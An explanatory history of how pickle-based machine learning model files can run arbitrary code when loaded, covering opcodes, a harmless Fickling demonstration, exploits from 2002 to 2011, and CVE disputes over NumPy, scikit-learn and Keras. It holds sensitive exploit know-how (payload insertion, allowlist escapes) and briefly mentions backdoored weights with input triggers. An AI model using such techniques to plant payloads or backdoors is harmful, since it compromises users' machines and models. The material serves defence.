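# Early warnings about malicious machine learning model files, and why they changed little at first

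## How a model file can run code when it is loaded

A trained machine learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Training takes a lot of computing, so people save the result in a model file, or checkpoint, that they or others can load later. The file stores the weights and sometimes the model's structure and other objects. Serialization turns objects in a computer's memory into bytes that can be stored or sent, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

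Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. Some of these instructions can call any function on the computer, so whoever writes the file can run a program of their choice on the computer of anyone who loads it. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution, and the hidden code the payload.

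Researchers began publishing exploits for pickle in 2002 and demonstrating them on model files in 2021, yet most people went on loading strangers' models without checks. Anyone can upload or download models on a model hub, a website for sharing them. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences in how programs read pickles.

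### What people expect to find in the file

Most of the bytes in a typical model file are data that a program reads and that do nothing by themselves. PyTorch, the main software framework for developing models, writes such files with a function called torch.save and reads them with torch.load. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that torch.save has written a ZIP archive by default since version 1.6.0. One folder in the archive holds the raw numbers. Beside it, a file named data.pkl holds a pickle of everything else, including the names and shapes of the tensors (grids of numbers) to which the raw numbers belong. Without data.pkl, a program can't tell which numbers belong to which tensor, so loading the model means running the pickle.

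PyTorch's developers recommend saving only the "state dict", a table that pairs each tensor with its name, rather than the Python object that represents the whole model. They give compatibility as the reason. PyTorch also uses pickle to save a state dict, so a user who follows this advice and downloads only "the weights" may still download a file that runs code when it is loaded.

It is hard to say how many users know this, but there is one small survey. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) showed several loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study concerned security. One script used PyTorch with no restriction on what the pickle could do. Respondents rated their comfort with it at an average of 5.9 out of 10, and 28 of the 53 named arbitrary code execution as a worry.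 The sample was recruited through social media and personal contacts and included nine security specialists, so it doesn't represent the whole field and, if anything, probably overstates awareness. The survey also dates from more than twenty years after the first pickle exploits.

The same researchers divide model formats into data-based ones, which describe a model declaratively, and code-based ones, such as pickle, which serialize the code objects themselves. Loading a data-based file can also run code, because the loading program may turn parts of the description back into functions and call them. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "models are code" in an exchange about Keras, another framework, whose newer files describe models in plain text. The risk depends on how much the loading program will do on the file's instructions, and with pickle that is almost anything.

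### Why pickle was convenient

Python programmers had good reasons to use pickle. It needs no installation and, as Batchelder notes in *Pickle's nine flaws*, no schema. Programmers can give it nearly any Python object without describing the data in advance, and get the object back with one line of code. This is ideal for researchers who want to stop a training run and resume it later, because the state of a half-trained model includes a good deal besides weights. PyTorch's developers built torch.save on top of pickle, and Inkawhich (2018), in the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models*, writes that the function can save models, tensors and dictionaries of all kinds of objects. Many people have therefore made and opened pickles through PyTorch without using the pickle module directly.

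The pickle format is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3%, but it counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures suggest that developers of new models have largely moved to other formats, while people still download older models that use pickle. The best known of the newer formats is Hugging Face's safetensors, which holds only tensors and a text header and has no instructions to run.

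### The pickle machine

Python reads a pickle with a small interpreter called the pickle machine, which runs the file's instructions, or opcodes, in order. The pickle machine keeps its working data on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. It stores objects that the file uses more than once in a separate area called the memo.

Most opcodes do simple things, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack or gathering several items into a list. The machine has no loops or conditions, and it can't add. But two of its opcodes give it access to the full Python language, so it is not safe, although *Never a dill moment*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, acknowledges that a reader could reasonably think it was.

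GLOBAL gives the name of a module, which is a unit of Python code, and the name of something inside it, usually a function or a class (a type of object). Python imports the module, finds the named item and puts it on the stack. Importing a module runs the code in it, so GLOBAL can have effects even if no later instruction uses that item.

REDUCE takes two items off the stack, a function and its arguments. Python calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack.

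STOP ends the process. Whatever is on top of the stack at that moment is the loaded object, and the user's program receives it.

GLOBAL and REDUCE are the simplest way to import and call something, but there are others. Qin and colleagues list STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the names from the stack, and a set of "extension" opcodes, which look up a name by its number in a registry. Other opcodes, such as NEWOBJ and BUILD, can run code while constructing an object or restoring its contents. Anyone trying to recognize a malicious pickle has to track all of these opcodes.

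### How an author chooses the function

Pickle files can call functions when loaded because the format's designers could not foresee every kind of object. Pickle has opcodes for Python's built-in numbers, strings and lists, but a programmer can define new classes, and only that programmer knows how to rebuild their objects. Pickle therefore lets a class include a method named `__reduce__`, which usually returns a function and the arguments to call it with, according to Python's *pickle* documentation. When Python saves an object of the class, it calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When Python loads the file, it imports the function by that name and calls it with those arguments.

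Kellas and colleagues describe a harmless example in which a machine learning library defines a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a filename and a function for reading weights from disk. When the file is loaded, Python calls the function, which reads the weights and restores the tensor. But by default pickle does not check that the function has anything to do with tensors, or even with rebuilding an object. The author of the class can name any function that exists on the computer that loads the file. An attacker can also do without a class and write the opcodes directly into the file.

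A pickle file holds the names of functions but not their code, so it can only call functions that exist on the machine that loads it. In *Dangerous Pickles*, the programmer Evan Sangaline (2017) tried to build a pickle that printed a message. He first put the message in a method of his own class, and loading failed wherever that class was missing. An attacker can largely avoid this limit by naming `exec`, a function built into Python that runs text as Python code. A pickle can hold any amount of text, so the attacker can store the code there and have `exec` run it.

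### A harmless example

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a page of the hub's documentation, shows the whole process with a file that prints a line of text. The version below follows it but rewords the messages. It uses Fickling, a tool for examining and editing pickles, to add one call to an ordinary pickled string.

```python
import pickle
from fickling.pickle import Pickled

program = Pickled.load(pickle.dumps("the data you asked for"))
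program.insert_python_exec('print("Hello from the file")')

with open("example.pkl", "wb") as f:
    program.dump(f)

with open("example.pkl", "rb") as f:
    print(pickle.load(f))
```

In the last two lines, the reader opens the file, loads it and shows the result. The pickle machine runs these instructions during loading.

| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
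| GLOBAL | Python finds the built-in function `exec` | `exec` |
| MARK | A marker goes on the stack | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | The text of the print command goes on the stack | `exec`, marker, text |
| TUPLE | Everything above the marker becomes one bundle of arguments | `exec`, (text) |
| REDUCE | Python calls `exec` on the text, and the greeting appears on the screen | `None` |
| PROTO, FRAME | The header of the original pickle, with no effect on the stack | `None` |
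| SHORT_BINUNICODE | The expected string goes on the stack | `None`, string |
| MEMOIZE | The string also goes into the memo | `None`, string |
| STOP | The top item goes back to the user's program | |

The screen then shows two lines:

```
Hello from the file
the data you asked for
```

The second line makes the method useful to an attacker. `exec` returns `None`, Python's value for no result, which stays unused at the bottom of the stack. The original string goes on top of it, and STOP returns that string. A user who loads a model in this way gets a working model. If the added code had copied a folder of private files and printed nothing, the screen would have shown only the second line.

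REDUCE comes before STOP, so the added code has finished running by the time the user's program has an object to inspect, and checking the model after loading it is too late. Python's *pickletools* module can instead print a file's opcodes without executing them, and pickle scanners automate the inspection by flagging suspicious imports. Some scanners use a denylist, which blocks the listed functions and permits all others, while others use an allowlist, which permits only the listed functions. PyTorch's own files call functions to rebuild tensors, so either kind of scanner must check which function a file names rather than treat every import or call as a sign of attack.

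### The warning in Python's documentation

Python's public documentation describes this risk. A boxed warning near the top of the pickle page reads, "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." The page also states that a malicious pickle can execute arbitrary code while Python loads it, and suggests safer formats for untrusted data, such as JSON, a plain-text data format.

In an older edition of the documentation, Python's developers wrote that pickle was "not intended to be secure against erroneous or maliciously constructed data" and told readers never to load data from an untrusted source. They gave the same advice as in the newer edition but didn't say that loading such data could run code, so a reader could take the warning to mean that a bad file might crash the program. Sangaline writes that he had read the warning countless times and often wondered what such data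 would look like, but found out only when he built some himself.

Both wordings of the warning leave readers to decide what to trust, and only people who look up pickle will see it. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.load* has a separate warning, which now reads "Never load data from an untrusted source." This advice is difficult to follow on a model hub, where nearly every file comes from someone the user has never met. A digital signature only partly helps because, as Hugging Face tells its users, it guarantees where a file came from but not that the file is safe.

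### Two dangers of a different kind

People who worry about downloaded models are often worried about the weights themselves. An attacker can alter a model's weights so that it misbehaves, for instance by giving wrong answers whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. The harm then comes from using the model, and a file that contains no instructions can carry such weights. A payload in a pickle attacks the computer when the file is loaded, even if nobody ever asks the model a question. An attack can also combine the two methods. Trail of Bits describe how code in a pickle could change the weights during loading, depending on the time of day or the name of the machine. The defenses still differ, since a format that shuts out payloads does not protect against poisoned weights.

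Memory bugs are the other danger. Any program that reads complicated files can contain a mistake that lets a malformed file overwrite parts of the computer's memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use this to run code. PyTorch has had such a bug in its restricted mode, weights_only, which limits torch.load to tensors and a short list of approved types and has been the default since version 2.6. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a crafted checkpoint that could corrupt memory even with this setting on.

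A memory bug may do as much damage as a malicious pickle, but the remedy is more familiar. Somebody reports the bug, it typically gets a number in the CVE catalogue (the public list of known software vulnerabilities), and the developers fix it. Pickle imports and calls functions by design, because that is how it rebuilds objects, and Python's developers can't remove this ability without breaking files that people rely on.

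## Pickle exploits before model sharing, 2002 to 2018

In *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module for Python versions*, Jeff Epler (2002) published a short program that builds and loads a malicious pickle. During loading, Python calls its built-in `open` function, which creates a file in the computer's temporary folder, before reporting an error. Epler also described a more harmful pickle that would add an account with full administrator rights and no password. He posted the exploit to a mailing list for Python programmers and to Bugtraq, where security researchers announced vulnerabilities.

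Epler wrote that people had always generally assumed a carefully crafted pickle could execute arbitrary code. But the manual for Python 1.5.2, which many Linux systems still included, made pickle seem fairly safe. It explained that pickle left out code objects and so avoided "the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program".

Epler's post only implied that people should move to Python 2.2, which he believed was free of the problem. He wrote that he knew of no program in which the hole led directly to a breach. Two months later, Ademar de Souza Reis (2002), an engineer at the Linux company Conectiva, was still asking other vendors in *python pickle module vuln* whether anyone was working on the problem.

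### A bug or a missing warning

Python's developers had already argued about this. In October 2001 one of them, Tim Peters (2001), opened an entry in the project's bug tracker titled *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, because a programmer, Paul Rubin, had complained that the manual did not make the dangers clear. Rubin added a link to a sample exploit the same day, nine months before Epler's post. He later named two pieces of software at risk. Python's own Cookie module could store pickled objects in a visitor's browser and load them when the visitor returned. Pyro, a library for calling functions on other computers, exchanged pickles over the internet. In both cases a stranger could send their own pickle and take over the server.

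Rubin wanted the developers to fix the code. He thought programmers would naturally want to load data from strangers, and a warning would leave them without a good way to do it. Jeremy Hylton, another developer, replied that pickle wasn't originally designed for this, so Rubin was asking for a new feature. By Rubin's account, Peters and Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, also thought fixing the manual was enough. Another developer, Barry Warsaw, rewrote the relevant pages that November and put off changes to the code.

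When Python's developers did change the code, in 2003, they removed the protection it had. Python 2.2 had blocked calls to certain functions during unpickling unless someone had marked them as safe. In their proposal for the next version, the developers called this "a false sense of security", because nobody had audited the code and known bugs made the check easy to get around. Van Rossum (2003), in *Support for graceful ZODB Class renaming*, wrote that he didn't think anyone should ever unpickle untrusted data. In a source code comment, the developers added that they knew of no use that would justify the expense of a proper security analysis. Rubin had offered two uses, but by then the developers had marked the risky Cookie classes for removal.

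One control remained. Peters pointed out that pickle makes all its imports through a method called `find_class`, which a programmer can replace with a stricter version. This helps only if the programmer already knows about the danger and is willing to write the restriction.

### A server that checked too late

In *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"*, a March 2011 post on the blog Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage described a server he had come across that expected each request to carry a login token in the form of a pickle containing some data and a signature. The server checked the signature against a secret key, but it had to load the pickle to reach the signature, so an attacker's code would run before the check could reject the token.

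Elhage wrote a class whose `__reduce__` method names Python's function for starting a program and gives it the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. To type into that shell from his own computer, he opened twenty connections to the server. The server numbered its connections in order, so he expected that one would almost certainly get the number 20, and he had the pickle attach the shell's input and output to that number.

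He wrote the post for Python programmers, hoping to teach someone not to use pickle on untrusted data. Nothing in it was novel, he wrote, but few of the friends he polled knew how easy the attack was. In a later post on Made of Bugs, *What's with ML software and pickles?*, he called his example one of the first public write-ups of an attack on a pickle-based system that he knew of, although the problem had been well known for years.

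### "Sour Pickles"

The security company SensePost encountered pickle through its work on memcached, a program that websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. Its researchers found memcached stores that anyone on the internet could read and change. SensePost's *Playing with Python Pickle #1* (2010) reports that pickles were the most common kind of data in them, apart from fragments of web pages. Some of the stores belonged to the US Public Broadcasting Service.

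The manual's warning about untrusted data is easy to miss here because a website's developers are unlikely to think of their own cache as an untrusted source. But a stranger who can write to the cache can supply the next pickle that the site loads.

In *Sour Pickles*, a paper for a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2011, Marco Slaviero worked out how much an attacker could do with a pickle exploit. The published exploits he found were simple examples, usually a single system command, and he considered none of them reliable enough for real use. He wrote for people who break into systems, usually with permission. According to the abstract on InfoconDB (*Sour Pickles*, 2011), the talk covered what to do after finding a bug, not how to find new ones.

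Slaviero's main technical obstacle was that pickle has no instruction for calling a method, which is a function that belongs to an object. An attacker could open a file, for example, but could not directly call its `read` method to get the contents. Slaviero got around this with two built-in Python functions, `getattr` and `apply`. The pickle calls `open` and stores the resulting file in the memo. It then uses `getattr` to look up `read` by name, and passes the method and the file to `apply`, which calls the method on the file. This let him turn any simple Python script without loops or conditions into pickle instructions. For anything more complicated, he wrapped ordinary Python code in a pickle that evaluates it.

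He also compared ways of putting the instructions into an existing pickle. Overwriting the whole pickle will probably crash the program that loads it, because the program expects a certain kind of object. Instructions placed at the front, as in the Fickling example, leave the original object intact. An attacker can also replace one item inside the pickle, such as a piece of text, with instructions that produce another item of the same type.

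Slaviero released two tools that automate this work:

- Converttopickle.py translates lines that resemble Python into pickle instructions.
- Anapickle lists the functions that a pickle calls and the text and numbers it contains, without loading it. It can then insert an exploit from a library that Slaviero had assembled, after checking that the types match.

In his demonstration of Anapickle, Slaviero started with a web page that Django, a framework for building websites, had stored as a pickle. He replaced the text of the page with instructions that read the first 1,000 bytes of the server's list of user accounts. The pickle still produced a normal web page, but with that part of the list on it. Other exploits in the library opened a remote shell or retrieved a Django site's secret key.

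### What the survey found

Slaviero also looked for vulnerable programs in public Python code, using two code search engines, Google Code Search and Nullege, and the 100 most downloaded Python applications on the hosting site SourceForge. He searched for obvious mistakes, such as passing part of a web request straight to pickle's load function, and for bug reports that contained pickle's typical error messages. He did not analyze any program's full source code. The paper reports "a number of vulnerable applications" but gives no totals, so it shows that the mistake existed in real software but not how common it was.

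One example was Peach, a tool for finding bugs in other programs. It sent pickles over the network, and an attacker could exploit it without knowing the password. Peach's author already knew about the problem. Another example was PyTables, a package for managing large datasets, which in some circumstances would unpickle the title of a new table. If a website let users choose table titles, they could therefore run code on it. Nothing in PyTables' documentation indicated this. At the conference, Slaviero demonstrated bugs in a library, a piece of security software, typical web applications, peer-to-peer software and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, according to SensePost's *BlackHat 2011 Presentation* (2011).

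The Linux bug, CVE-2011-2520, was in a tool for changing firewall settings. Its graphical interface sent pickles to a background program that ran with full administrator rights, so a user who was allowed to change the firewall could gain those rights. Red Hat's engineers noted that such users had equivalent rights anyway in the default setup. They still replaced pickle with JSON, and Red Hat (2011) released the update on 18 July, 17 days before the talk. Red Hat could change the format everywhere at once because it maintained the programs at both ends, as well as a printer tool that used the same messages.

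Few programmers were in a position to do the same, and Slaviero's general advice was stricter. He told developers never to pass pickles between parties who don't fully trust each other, to sign stored pickles and check the signature before loading, to restrict who can change the files, and to consider another format. He advised against filtering a pickle's contents, writing "Either trust completely or discard." Even when an allowlist permitted only four built-in functions, including `getattr`, he had been able to escape it and load anything he liked.

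In *Good news and bad news on Python sockets and pickle*, Kurt Seifried (2014) looked at about 8,072 popular Python packages for Red Hat and found few that unpickled untrusted data. Most of those that did took pickles from memcached or from ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. He thought that malicious data in those channels would compromise the software anyway, and asked whether such cases deserved a CVE number. One already had a number, a 2012 entry for the storage software OpenStack Swift, which kept pickles in memcached.

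Lincoln Loop's *Playing with Pickle Security* was less reassuring. It reported that a search for pickle's load function on the code-sharing site GitHub returned 36,375 results, and that finding and exploiting a vulnerable project used by companies took about ten minutes. The count means little, since most of those calls may load a program's own data. But the code printed to illustrate the flaw was a ZeroMQ server that accepted messages from any computer, so Seifried was probably too quick to set such programs aside. The post also proposed putting the warning where programmers would see it, for instance by renaming the function `load_trusted_string`.

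### Advice to programmers, 2014 to 2018

In *Pickles are for Delis, not for Software* (2014), Alex Gaynor addressed intermediate programmers at PyCon, the main Python conference. He was a director of the Python Software Foundation, so the warning now came from someone close to the language's leadership. He showed a pickle, made from a class named WhatEvenIsSecurity, that lists the files in a folder when Python loads it. Much of the talk was about maintenance, including the risk that old pickles of a class may stop working if a programmer renames something inside it. He recommended writing objects out as JSON with a version number. One listener's summary, in Rhizome's *PyCon Montréal Part 1* (2014), records that Gaynor thought pickle's stack machine design was a disadvantage, but does not mention security.

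Sangaline's 2017 article was for curious readers who knew a little Python. Before he built his working exploit, he found a comment in Python's source code suggesting that pickle would call only approved functions. He looked into it and learned that the developers had removed that check fourteen years earlier. His article explained in detail how to make a malicious pickle, but its only advice on avoiding one was to repeat the manual's warning.

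Alex Willmer took up the question that Rubin had raised in 2001. In his PyCon UK abstract for *Rehabilitating Pickle*, listed on PyVideo, he asked whether programmers can use pickle safely and presented it as a possible way for Python programs and distributed systems to communicate. In slides for the same talk at another conference, Willmer (2018) replaced `find_class` with a version that allows only two harmless types. This stops a pickle from importing anything else, but he listed attacks that might remain. A small file can describe nested lists that take up enormous amounts of memory when a program expands them, and a malformed file can exploit bugs in the loading program. He also advised against using pickle for long-term storage, which is what a model file is for.

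### Scientific data and trained models

Epler's post, Elhage's 2011 post and the slides by Gaynor and Willmer do not mention scientific data or trained models. Elhage's post about machine learning came in 2023. Sangaline mentions machine learning once, in a closing advertisement for his firm's services. Slaviero came closest when he discussed PyTables, which he described as common in simulations and the geosciences, but the danger he identified was a table's title on a website, and he did not discuss researchers sharing files. One of his general scenarios, in which a server sends a malicious pickle to someone downloading from it, does fit a model hub. He had little reason to think of models in 2011, since machine learning frameworks began saving them as pickles after "Sour Pickles", according to the abstract of a 2022 talk in the video archive of the library TIB.

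The exception was Laurens Van Houtven, a security specialist known as lvh. In *Advanced Pickle Security*, a 2018 talk at the regional conference PyOhio, lvh observed that pickle was especially popular in scientific Python and that many of its users had good reasons for choosing it, so "just telling them not to isn't very helpful".

Van Houtven's *pikara* describes a library that checks a pickle against a set of constraints without loading it, and can apply some of the same constraints during loading. The user can give it sample pickles that are supposed to be safe. Van Houtven warned that pikara would not help if the samples were dangerous. He gave the example of a machine learning model containing an array from NumPy, a numerical library, whose own loading code turned out to have a flaw. The user in this example is saving their own model, and Van Houtven does not mention downloading one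 from a stranger in his warning.

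## How NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow answered earlier warnings

A user soon filed a more general complaint about NumPy, the numerical library in lvh's example. Issue 12759 on NumPy's bug tracker reported that `numpy.load`, the standard function for reading saved arrays, would run commands from a crafted file. An attacker could share such a file on the internet and wait for someone to load it. The problem entered the CVE catalogue as CVE-2019-6446 on 16 January 2019, according to *CVE-2019-6446* (2019), an entry in OSV's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software.

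The cause was NumPy's use of pickle. Most NumPy arrays are grids of numbers, but an array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, and NumPy saves these "object arrays" as pickles. The person who makes the file decides which kind it contains, so someone who expected a table of measurements could load a pickle without knowing it.

NumPy's developers already knew about the danger. In version 1.10.0 they had added the `allow_pickle` setting, which lets programmers refuse pickled data, but they had left pickle loading on by default. The manual's description of the setting included a warning that loading pickled data can execute arbitrary code. This warning was easy to miss. In the discussion in Red Hat's *CVE-2019-6446 numpy* (2019), two of the company's engineers examined its NumPy packages and concluded that the documentation did not explain the risk. A third engineer pointed them to the warning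 the next day.

### The argument in issue 12759

Hardly anyone in the discussion defended the old default. People disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability and how quickly NumPy could change it.

One participant thought the behavior should not be called a vulnerability because the function worked as documented and designed, and asked the maintainer of the NumPy package for Fedora, a Linux distribution, what Fedora did about the same feature in Python itself. Another called the CVE "largely bogus" but agreed that, from the start, NumPy should have loaded object arrays only on request. The default existed for historical reasons, and people had suggested changing it before.

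A longtime NumPy user conceded only that the behavior was documented, and asked for a "Big Red Warning" in the manual. NumPy's developers added one. The request was reasonable, because a programmer can know that pickle is dangerous without knowing that `numpy.load` uses it.

The main objection to a safer default was that it would break existing work. A participant who favored the change still expected it to be a nuisance for scientists who were only sharing data in the lab or reloading their own files. Those users could turn pickles back on by adding `allow_pickle=True`, but the oldest versions of NumPy did not recognize that setting, so code that had to run on both old and new versions would need a workaround. The participant proposed adding a prominent warning first and changing the default one or two releases later. Version 1.17 seemed a realistic place to start.

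The CVE number also created work for Linux distributions. Fedora's maintainer asked how to reduce the risk in the packaged version. One of the NumPy developers explained, with some irritation, that once a CVE number exists, distributions have to do something whether or not there is a bug. Their customers expect it, and the tools companies use to track vulnerabilities leave little room for nuance. The developer added that NumPy had no customers, so it didn't necessarily have to take this into account. But Fedora's maintainer was willing to close Fedora's own report if the behavior was intentional and documented, "especially if safe is the default".

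### What the Linux distributions did

The distributions responded differently to the same CVE. SUSE turned off pickle loading by default in its own copy of NumPy on 18 February 2019, about a month after the CVE appeared. SUSE's *Security update for python-numpy* (2019) warned customers that the update might break their applications. openSUSE's notice of the same name told users to turn pickles back on only for trusted input.

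Debian's notes, reproduced in Freexian's *CVE-2019-6446*, describe the behavior as intended and documented. Debian considered the problem fixed from the first version it shipped with the `allow_pickle` setting, and left the choice to NumPy's users. It therefore listed version 1.16.2 as fixed, although that version still loaded pickles by default and OSV lists it as affected.

Scott Gayou of Red Hat lowered the severity from "important" to "moderate". He reasoned that an attacker would need a web service that passed untrusted data to `numpy.load`. He thought this possible but unlikely, and a brief search of the packages Red Hat supported found no such service. His estimate left out the attack that the user who opened issue 12759 had described, in which a person downloads a file and loads it. People usually load a stranger's model this way. The web service was also plausible. A change linked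 from the NumPy issue turned pickles off in another program, where one function passed any string it received to `numpy.load`, though the change does not show whether strangers could supply the string.

Gayou still agreed that the safer default was the right fix, and Red Hat released it for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 on 5 November 2019.

### Why NumPy could change the default cheaply

NumPy's developers made the change within months, sooner than the discussion had suggested. They put it in version 1.16.3, mostly a bug-fix release, instead of waiting for 1.17. Since then, `numpy.load` has loaded object arrays only if the programmer sets `allow_pickle=True`. The release notes describe this as a backwards incompatible change made in response to CVE-2019-6446.

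That wording is good evidence that the CVE made a difference. The developers had known about the danger since at least version 1.10.0 and had heard the same proposal before, but they acted only after the CVE appeared. They did not need an attack to persuade them. Before a fixed version was available, the security company Snyk wrote that it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

The change also caused little disruption, because ordinary numeric arrays do not need pickle. NumPy writes a short header giving the number type and the array's shape, followed by the raw numbers, and this is enough to rebuild the array. Most users could therefore load their files as before. People with object arrays got an error, which they could avoid by adding one setting to their code. The code change was small too. In the function that reads arrays, CentOS's patch for an older version of NumPy changes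 that setting's default from `True` to `False` and leaves the rest of the function's definition unchanged.

PyTorch could not copy this because even a file of plain weights contains a pickle. Its developers did not change their default until version 2.6.

### scikit-learn and the user's responsibility

scikit-learn is a Python library of standard machine learning methods, such as decision trees. Many of its users save trained models with joblib, a separate library that builds on pickle. MITRE's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020), published on 15 May 2020, describes how an attacker can write a file that runs system commands when a user passes it to `joblib.load`. The method is the one Elhage had used in 2011.

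MITRE, the non-profit organization that published the entry, marked it as disputed. In a note, MITRE says unnamed "third parties" object because the documentation calls `joblib.load` unsafe and users are responsible for using it securely. MITRE also links to the section of scikit-learn's manual on the security and maintainability limits of saved models. The note doesn't show whether any of the objectors worked on scikit-learn.

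People had made the same argument about NumPy, but NumPy users could refuse pickles and still load numeric arrays. A saved scikit-learn model is a Python object with its own class, settings and learned values, and joblib uses pickle to rebuild it, so without pickle users couldn't have loaded their models at all. Making loading safe would have required either an allowlist of the classes that scikit-learn's models need or a different format. In practice, using `joblib.load` securely means loading models only from people you trust.

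### TensorFlow's models are programs

Models in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, can be dangerous even without pickle. TensorFlow represents a model as a graph, a network of operations that the framework carries out in order. Some of these operations can read and write files or send data over the internet. In an early version of their security policy, TensorFlow's developers therefore wrote that models "are programs" and that users should treat them as such. They warned that a stranger who supplied only the saved graph could effectively run arbitrary code, and they told users always to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

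In TensorFlow, a "checkpoint" is usually a file of learned values stored separately from the graph. According to the policy, even this file can be dangerous. If a stored value determines whether a graph runs a harmless branch or an unsafe one, whoever supplies the checkpoint can choose the unsafe branch without changing the graph.

TensorFlow's developers also defined what they would count as a vulnerability. An operation meant for writing files is working as intended when it writes one, but if an operation for multiplying matrices lets an attacker run code, that is a vulnerability. By this definition, a malicious model that uses TensorFlow's ordinary features does not reveal a flaw in TensorFlow.

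TensorFlow's policy probably dates from early 2018. The early version includes an encryption key for confidential vulnerability reports, timestamped 26 January 2018. The timestamp is only a clue, because the developers could have added the key to an existing text or put an older key in a later one. The wording was certainly in place by 26 November 2019, the date on another copy of the policy.

The timing suggests a connection with Tencent, the Chinese internet company. In December 2017 its Blade security team announced that it had found a serious flaw in TensorFlow and reported it to Google (TechNode, 2017). Blade's head, Yang Yong, said a hacker could probably take control of a robot if its designer had used the vulnerable component to program it. *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* (Dou, 2017) reported that Blade had sent Google the details and asked it to change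 the code. Neither article gives a technical explanation of the flaw.

TensorFlow's list of security advisories gives a better idea of what Blade found. The seven earliest entries all credit the team. They include errors in reading image files, a configuration file and a file that accompanies a checkpoint, and most involve memory errors. TensorFlow's developers count such errors as vulnerabilities and fix them. Blade's reports may well have encouraged Google to set up a formal way to receive more, but no source states that they prompted the policy. The reports also don't explain the warning that models are programs, because that warning concerns features that work as intended.

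In the current, stricter version, TensorFlow's developers equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and do not count harm from uses they discourage as a vulnerability. They acknowledge that there are no good ways to detect a malicious model, and again recommend using a sandbox.

This policy is clear, but it depends on users knowing about it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and companies handle vulnerability reports, challenged it in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow, lets developers put any Python function into a model as a "Lambda layer". Older versions ran that function without checking it. Google considered the documentation sufficient and did not regard the problem as a vulnerability. CERT/CC published a CVE anyway to give users a reason to update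 to Keras 2.13, which refuses Lambda layers by default in the newest file format.

CERT/CC argued that the many new developers downloading models from hubs might reasonably assume that a model only computes predictions and would not, for example, contact another computer. It wanted makers of machine learning software to bring their written policies and software closer to these assumptions. The update only partly did this, because Keras 2.13 still did not check models saved in the older formats.

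Researchers have kept finding ways to hide attacks in TensorFlow models. *My model is malware to you* (2025) presents one that misuses TensorFlow's own functions. Besides telling users to be careful, Google now advises people who make models to consider a safe file format before they start, or to convert the model before sharing it (*The New Frontier of Security*, 2025).

### What "disputed" means in a CVE record

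Anyone can object to a CVE record. In its first formal policy on disputes, the CVE Program (2022), which runs the catalogue, gave the example of a researcher who reports a vulnerability when the maintainer believes the software is behaving as intended. If there isn't enough information to prove either side right, the record can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The two sides may agree on every technical fact. In the `joblib.load` dispute, for example, nobody denied that a crafted file could run commands.

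A disputed record is different from a rejected one, which the CVE Program has withdrawn. Some maintainers would prefer rejection. The maintainer of the download tool curl complained on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that MITRE had marked a report as disputed when he thought it had no merit. The disputed tag can stay indefinitely, according to the description of *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the podcast We Speak CVE with three members of the program's board. The program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a discussion of permanently disputed entries. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others saw more value in showing readers both views.

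CVE records are rarely disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 40,480 records with 2025 numbers, of which 120 were disputed in early January 2026. The CVE program had rejected another 18 after a dispute.

A "disputed" tag on a vulnerability entry doesn't determine whether developers will change anything. *A Systematic Analysis of Debated Vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database* (Elder and Williams, 2019) examined the 2018 entries that had been disputed or rejected over whether they were real vulnerabilities. Maintainers had started 90% of the debates. In the 53 debates where their plans were clear, they intended to change the code in 22 and to make no change in 23. In the other eight, they planned to change the documentation or treated the report as a feature request. NumPy's developers changed their default even though Launchpad's *CVE 2019-6446* shows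 the entry marked as disputed.

The current rules would give NumPy's critics a stronger case. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organizations that assign CVE numbers should generally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, though they may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. If developers change a default to address a vulnerability, these organizations should accept that the old default was a vulnerability. The rules don't apply to older records, and they would not settle the argument over `joblib.load`, which had no safer setting to make the default.

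A CVE normally puts pressure on developers. Once it is public, security scanners flag the software and users ask for a fix, as JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes. This pressure can continue after a fix. One user asked NumPy's developers to close issue 12759 because a scanner still reported the library as vulnerable.

With scikit-learn, the dispute over the vulnerability gave distributors a reason to wait. They usually take security fixes from a project's own developers, and developers who regard the behavior as documented and intended have nothing to fix. A note for Ubuntu, copied in Vulners' *UB:CVE-2020-13092*, reads "no patch seems to be available considering that the vulnerability is disputed". Debian's *CVE-2020-13092* still lists scikit-learn 1.9.0 as vulnerable, although the CVE itself names versions only up to 0.23.0.

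## Fickling and the report to PyTorch in 2021

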